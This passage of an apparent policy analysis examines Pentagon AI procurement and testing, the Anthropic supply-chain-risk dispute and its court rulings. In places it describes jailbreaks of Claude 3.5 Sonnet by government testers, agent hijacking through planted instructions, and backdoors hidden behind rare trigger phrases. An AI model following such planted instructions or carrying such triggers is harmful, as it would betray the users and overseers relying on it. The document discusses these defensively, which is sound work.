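The other was a family of small drones that the Army wanted to carry out missions with little human direction. The Army cancelled their operational demonstration in 2024 because the technology was immature, then moved their replacement to its urgent purchasing route. Because of that move, DOT&E stopped overseeing the original programme. Unless DOT&E adds the replacement to its oversight list, the move will have ended independent oversight of a highly autonomous system that had not been ready for a trial.

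### What happens after a prototype

The test office can examine only the systems it knows about, and the Pentagon keeps poor records of what happens to its prototypes. Pentagon spending through other transaction agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). About $16 billion of the 2024 total paid for prototypes. The Pentagon can move a prototype into production through either another such agreement or a standard contract, but it systematically tracks only the agreements.

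Officials report the standard contracts in a yearly survey that they fill in by hand. For fiscal 2023 they reported 48 standard production contracts that had followed prototypes, but GAO found that only seven fit that description. Most of the others were other transaction agreements. Pentagon officials said they had accidentally left a field out of the survey form. Without reliable records, the Pentagon can't tell how often its prototypes turn into equipment that soldiers use, so it has little basis for claiming that the faster route works. It accepted GAO's recommendation to track these contracts but had not carried it out when GAO last updated the report's status.

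The records also omit some suppliers' names. Many agreements go through consortia, groups of firms that an outside organisation manages for the government. In 395 of 2,431 entries from fiscal 2023 and 2024, the database named the managing organisation instead of the firm doing the work. Contracting officers have the firms' names in their own files, but outsiders can't check suppliers that the database doesn't name.

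GAO also examined 18 weapon programmes that had used these agreements for prototypes. Ten had moved or planned to move to standard contracts for later development and production. Officials wanted more information about suppliers' costs and easier access to Pentagon auditors. The government can also end work under a standard contract on its own authority, whereas some of the other agreements let a supplier withdraw without the government's consent. One official who had signed a production agreement thought a standard contract would have produced a better deal.

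The sample covers missiles, artillery, air defence and satellites, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. Officials thought small software projects were better suited to going straight from prototype to production. In March 2025 Hegseth had already made other transaction agreements the default for programmes on the Pentagon's software route.

The Army's augmented-reality headset shows the risk of signing a large production agreement long before there is proof that soldiers can use the product. Microsoft modified its commercial headset for soldiers, and the Army signed a production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion. By April 2025, after years of technical trouble, the Army had committed about $1.4 billion. DOT&E reported that the Army cancelled an operational assessment due that month and no longer planned to test, produce or field any version of the headset.

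### Whether to field first or test first

Hegseth defended early fielding in November 2025 by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". He meant that a flawed purchase may be less dangerous than sending soldiers to war with old equipment. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy applies the same preference for speed.

NGC2 supports part of this argument. Chiulli found the faults early, and the Army could fix them while one division was trying the prototype. GAO also favours early and repeated tests. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that in December 2025 GAO criticised the Pentagon for policies that did not consistently involve testers early or gather users' opinions repeatedly. A long development that ends in one large test can leave a serious fault undiscovered until it is very expensive to fix.

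But early use helps only if someone independent records what goes wrong. In February 2024 the Army sent four prototype laser vehicles overseas. DOT&E began overseeing the programme the following month. It planned to report on the early fielding but dropped the report when the Army ended the programme. The Army may well have learned a great deal from the vehicles, but Congress never received DOT&E's independent assessment.

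Speed also depends on whether the technology is ready. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) finds that the Pentagon still struggles to deliver quickly and within budget, and claims in its title that requiring mature technologies could enable rapid delivery. GAO's review of prototypes includes a howitzer project that the Army cancelled in 2023. The howitzer's new gun tube and turret could not withstand repeated firing, a problem that an earlier production contract would not have solved.

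Supporters and critics of early fielding disagree more about when an army should start to depend on prototypes than about the prototypes themselves. The Army could let one division use NGC2 in exercises under an interim authority to test, but let other divisions adopt it only after independent hackers have attacked it and it has undergone an operational test. Soldiers would still get early versions to criticise, and the supplier would receive the larger order only if the system passed the tests. Germany's budget committee set a similar limit when it allowed the army to buy series-produced attack drones only after they had qualified.

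## Language models for the Pentagon

The Army commissioned NGC2 for its own soldiers, but the Pentagon also buys large language models, which companies develop mainly for the public and then adapt for government work. These models learn patterns from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write software, or use other programs to carry out multi-step tasks. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements with four American suppliers. Less than eight months later it declared one of them, Anthropic, a risk to national security after a dispute over contract terms rather than a failed test.

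### Four agreements with $200 million ceilings

The four companies were Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which make the models Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that the companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps with little supervision. The Pentagon did not specify which missions the workflows were for.

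All four were other transaction agreements. When the Pentagon announced OpenAI's in June, it committed just under $2 million, about 1% of the agreement's ceiling. Starting with a small commitment limits the loss if a model performs poorly, but such an agreement can also lead to a production contract without another competition. The announcement did not explain how officials had compared the companies or what they had tested.

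GAO found that in some federal AI purchases, the supplier had introduced a product to an agency that had no specific AI requirement. This can make sense for a new technology whose uses officials are still discovering, but it leaves testers with no stated need to judge the product against.

The vetting of Anthropic is the best documented because the company later sued. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency spent 18 months vetting the company before clearing it for Top Secret work. Military users had been working with Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, since March 2025, and in June 2025 Claude received the highest cloud security approvals for unclassified government data. These checks covered the company's trustworthiness and the security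 of its systems, and officials raised no supply chain concern about Anthropic before the dispute.

### Grok's late inclusion

On 8 July 2025, six days before the Pentagon's announcement, Grok posted antisemitic comments on Musk's social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed a code change that it said had been live for 16 hours and had made Grok echo users' posts, including extremist ones. xAI did not publish Grok 4's model card, a document describing its safety tests, until August, about five weeks after the announcement.

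A former Pentagon official told NBC News that xAI had not been part of the discussions before he left in March 2025. That September, Senator Warren wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department had chosen xAI and how it would handle Grok's false or offensive answers. Musk had spent months in the White House cutting federal spending, which gave her reason to ask about favouritism.

The late addition is weak evidence of it, though. Albon noted that Trump and Musk had fallen out publicly by then, and that Trump had threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts. xAI also had a model worth considering, and a fourth supplier gives the Pentagon more choice. What officials checked in the six days after Grok's outburst matters more, but the Pentagon has not published that information.

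The agreement remained in place, and in January 2026 Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would add Grok to its networks, while regulators in several countries were objecting to Grok's sexualised images of real people. Warren wrote to him again in March, this time about Grok's access to classified networks.

### Thirty days to field a new model

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. He wanted the newest models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for future purchases. He also created a board to remove obstacles, which can waive any requirement not set by statute. He listed authorities to operate, testing and certification as possible obstacles. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not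 quite do what people intend.

The board's power depends on where each requirement comes from.

| Check | Source of the rule | Can the Pentagon waive it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Competition for ordinary contracts | Statute | Only through the exceptions in the statute |
| Operational tests of major weapon programmes | Statute | No |
| Protecting computer systems from attack | Statute | No |
| The steps for granting an authority to operate | Mostly Pentagon rules | Largely |
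| Senior review of some autonomous weapons | Pentagon directive | Yes, for urgent military need |
| Ethical principles for military AI | Pentagon policy | Yes |

The statutory protections for language models are weaker than they look. The law on operational testing covers major weapon programmes, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot on office computers. Nearly all the rules written specifically for AI are internal, so the board can waive them.

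Frequent releases would also make the 30-day deadline harder to meet. If four suppliers each released a major model every three months, testers would have to finish one about every 23 days, and the Pentagon had recently cut its test office. A short deadline is reasonable for software that summarises meeting notes, but the same 30 days could apply to a model that helps analysts choose targets.

Hegseth also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services, and this order caused the dispute with Anthropic.

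### The two limits Anthropic kept

Anthropic's terms for military customers already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked the company to drop all remaining restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop all but its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which AI would kill without a human decision.

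Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. Anthropic's objection on surveillance was mainly legal. It believed that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it couldn't accept the limits.

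The Pentagon objected that elected leaders and the law should decide how the armed forces fight. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that officials could call the company for a real-time exception. No commander would want to depend on such a call. Michael also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on media reports in the court record to identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

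Thayer (2026) made the department's case more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of technology that a mission depends on. The argument is strong where a limit is vague. Officers can plan around a clear ban, but they may disagree with the company about what counts as "mass" surveillance.

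However, Anthropic had no technical means of stopping uses that the limits forbade. It also could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so it might never find out if the Pentagon broke the terms.

### From a contract dispute to a security designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but demanded that the company accept all lawful uses of Claude by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits.

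Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that he had no legal authority for that ban.

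Congress wrote section 3252, the first of the two laws that Hegseth used, to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier without the usual hearing, but he must consult officials, determine in writing that milder measures are not reasonably available, and tell Congress which ones he considered. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

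The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Hegseth had not properly followed these steps. Michael wrote the risk assessment himself while still negotiating with Anthropic. His four-page memo is dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Hegseth signed the designation the next day. He stated that milder measures were unavailable, but neither the file nor his six identical letters to congressional committees discussed any.

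On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here." The same day Anthropic received the letter declaring it a risk.

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, heard the case about section 3252. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the case about a 2018 law on federal supply chain security.

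Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation in April. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It upheld that designation 2–1 on 25 September.

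| Question | Lin, August 2026 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What is a supply chain risk? | An adversary's sabotage or covert subversion | Also "manipulation" by anyone, even with good motives |
| Was there time to hear Anthropic first? | Yes; officials showed no urgency | No; a hearing afterwards was enough |
| Why did officials act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
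| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the courts also read the same events differently, and Lin had the better evidence on urgency. The Pentagon decides when to install a new version of Claude, so it could have refused any update while it heard the company's answer. It also gave itself about six months to remove a product it described as an unacceptable threat, and an official who truly expected sabotage during a war would hardly wait that long.

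A short exchange of letters before the designation could also have exposed a factual mistake. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it can't reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Government lawyers then dropped the claim and argued instead that the company might corrupt a future version.

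The D.C. Circuit treated any failure to give earlier notice as harmless, because Anthropic responded to the Pentagon's materials after 19 March and Hegseth rejected its arguments in June. Hegseth had ended his public announcement with the words "This decision is final," but the court's reasoning depends on officials listening as openly after such an announcement as before it.

The majority's best argument was about updates. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the judges wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Judge Gregory Katsas said at the May hearing that the model "might not work in ways the government wants", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That risk applies to every supplier's model. In Lin's court, government lawyers conceded that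 Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect, and relied instead on a loss of trust in the company.

The August judgment did not end the exclusion, because the designation under the 2018 law remained in force. Michael announced on 3 September that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to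 grant the request because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are too few to support a confident forecast.

### Vendor vetting as a sanction

Neither court doubted that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. It could have let the agreement lapse, bought from OpenAI or Google and accepted Anthropic's help with the transition. The government replied that this would not stop other contractors from using Claude as a component in their products. That is a valid concern, but Michael did not mention it in his memo, and Lin pointed out that ordinary procurement rules also restrict subcontractors.

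A designation does far more damage than a lost contract. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and one partner replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to weapons. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. After the September ruling, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

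Such a penalty can also make vetting less informative. A supplier knows its model's weaknesses better than the buyer does, so officials need the supplier to disclose them. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was not ready for a particular use. If that admission can lead to exclusion, the next company has a reason to keep quiet. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, similarly said that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

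The government's other actions make the finding of risk harder to believe. In April 2026 Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos, a new model with strong hacking abilities. The National Security Agency and NASA began using it, according to news reports in the court record. White House officials discussed working together on it. Officials might reasonably accept a risk in one agency that they reject in another, but the government gave Lin no evidence explaining the difference.

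### How fast the Pentagon replaced Claude

Within hours of Hegseth's post, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. On 1 May, nine weeks after the break with Anthropic, the Pentagon announced agreements with a larger group of companies to run AI on classified networks. The group included Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and SpaceX, which had by then merged with xAI.

Removing Claude took longer. In June Michael said the department was about two-thirds of the way through the change, according to MeriTalk. A government lawyer later said the department intended to finish by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. The removal would then have taken seven months, about a month more than Hegseth had allowed.

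Seven months is still short compared with the 36 months that Pentagon officials estimated for moving a Navy command away from one cloud supplier. The two jobs differ in size and kind, but this rough comparison suggests that language models may be easier to replace than the platforms around them, because another model can often accept the same written instructions. Staff would still have to repeat their tests, since a prompt that works well with Claude may produce errors with GPT or Gemini. Buying the replacement within hours left little time for those tests.

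### What the existing tests cover

The judges in Washington doubted that tests could make Anthropic's next model safe to install. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and the companies that host Claude do evaluate each model before it is approved for operational use. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these evaluations. The court's description comes from an Anthropic executive, but the government did not dispute it and relied on it in its own arguments.

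Testing of this kind is independent of the supplier, which is more than many buyers in other cases achieved. It finds common faults much better than rare ones. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 10,000, and testers try 2,000 prompts. The chance that they never see the fault is

(1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 82%

If staff then send the model 100,000 prompts a day, about ten of its answers will be dangerous. A saboteur would hide a fault more carefully, so that only an unusual phrase would trigger it. The Pentagon's worry about hidden changes is therefore reasonable, but excluding one company leaves the same risk in the others' models. The worry is a reason to test every supplier's models more thoroughly and limit what they can do unsupervised.

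The government's main civilian tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Under voluntary agreements, it tests some companies' models before release, mainly for abilities that could help someone carry out cyberattacks or make biological or chemical weapons. In 2024, under its earlier name, it worked with its British counterpart to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they got past the model's safeguards in most cases. In 2025 it tested whether hidden instructions could hijack AI agents. Agents that used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents that used American models.

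The hijacking test is the more useful one for an army, because an enemy could plant instructions in captured documents or foreign websites that a military AI agent might read. But the centre mostly studies what a criminal could do with a model, rather than how often the model will mislead an honest user, which is what a commander needs to know.

Companies publish the results of their own tests in system cards, which accompany major releases and usually cover dangerous knowledge, deception and resistance to misuse. But a system card describes the public product, and a military version may have different training and fewer restrictions. This difference affected the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

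A public score can mislead a military buyer when refusals are counted as successes. A model that declines to explain how a nerve agent works scores well on a system card, but a unit treating soldiers exposed to the agent needs that explanation.

None of these tests measures how a model affects decisions in war. Officers under pressure may accept a fluent but wrong summary, and a model that answers single questions well can still compound a small mistake over a long task. The Pentagon could test for this by giving two groups of analysts the same 100 intelligence reports, ten of them false, and letting only one group use the model. Observers would count how many false reports each group believed and time how long each group took. Before the Pentagon puts a language model into a targeting system such as Maven, testers should repeat the exercise with the whole system.

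Anthropic's claim that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons could also have been tested. The two sides could have agreed on a simulated trial, a maximum error rate, and judges from outside both organisations. The limit on using Claude in such weapons would have stayed until a version passed. The trial would have measured Claude's reliability rather than leaving it a question of trust, though it would not have settled the moral objection to such weapons or the argument about surveillance.

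### Contract terms in place of public rules

OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and said that its agreement still protected limits much like Anthropic's. The published terms bar the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI would also keep its own safeguards running and involve staff with security clearances. Amodei called this "safety theater" in a leaked memo to employees. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but critics without one also pointed to gaps. Within days OpenAI added a clause against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed the deal.

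The quick amendment is a good sign that OpenAI is willing to correct a mistake. It also shows how much depended on a text that two parties had negotiated at great speed. Most citizens will never see the full contract, and only the company or the government can enforce it. A company that depends on the Pentagon for revenue may hesitate to complain about a breach.

A contract that allows "any lawful use" protects people only as far as the law does. American agencies can often buy commercial data, such as location records from phone apps, without a warrant. Until recently they needed many analysts to work out the details of one person's life from such data, but a language model could do it for millions of people. The main rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's own directive, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not ban the weapons. A later secretary could rewrite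 it. OpenAI said its contract holds the department to the standards in force at signing, but that promise covers only OpenAI's models.

Hegseth had a point when he objected to unelected executives deciding such matters. Anthropic's limits should apply to every supplier if they are wise, and the company should not be able to impose them if they are foolish. Private limits can still be useful until Congress decides, since they took effect at once and the Pentagon worked under Anthropic's for about two years. But they stop applying when the buyer changes supplier, as the Pentagon did.

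Congress has so far legislated mostly on assessment and reporting. The defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to set up a team to develop a common framework for assessing AI models. It also requires officials to tell Congress when they waive the directive on autonomous weapons. Notice after a waiver can't prevent a bad decision, but it makes repeated waivers harder to keep secret.

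In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill that would go further, barring the Pentagon from using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or launch nuclear weapons, and from letting autonomous weapons kill without human authorisation. The annual defence bill for fiscal 2027, still before Congress in early December, could make such limits law. Every supplier would then work under the same rules, and a company could point out a breach without defending its own terms of service.
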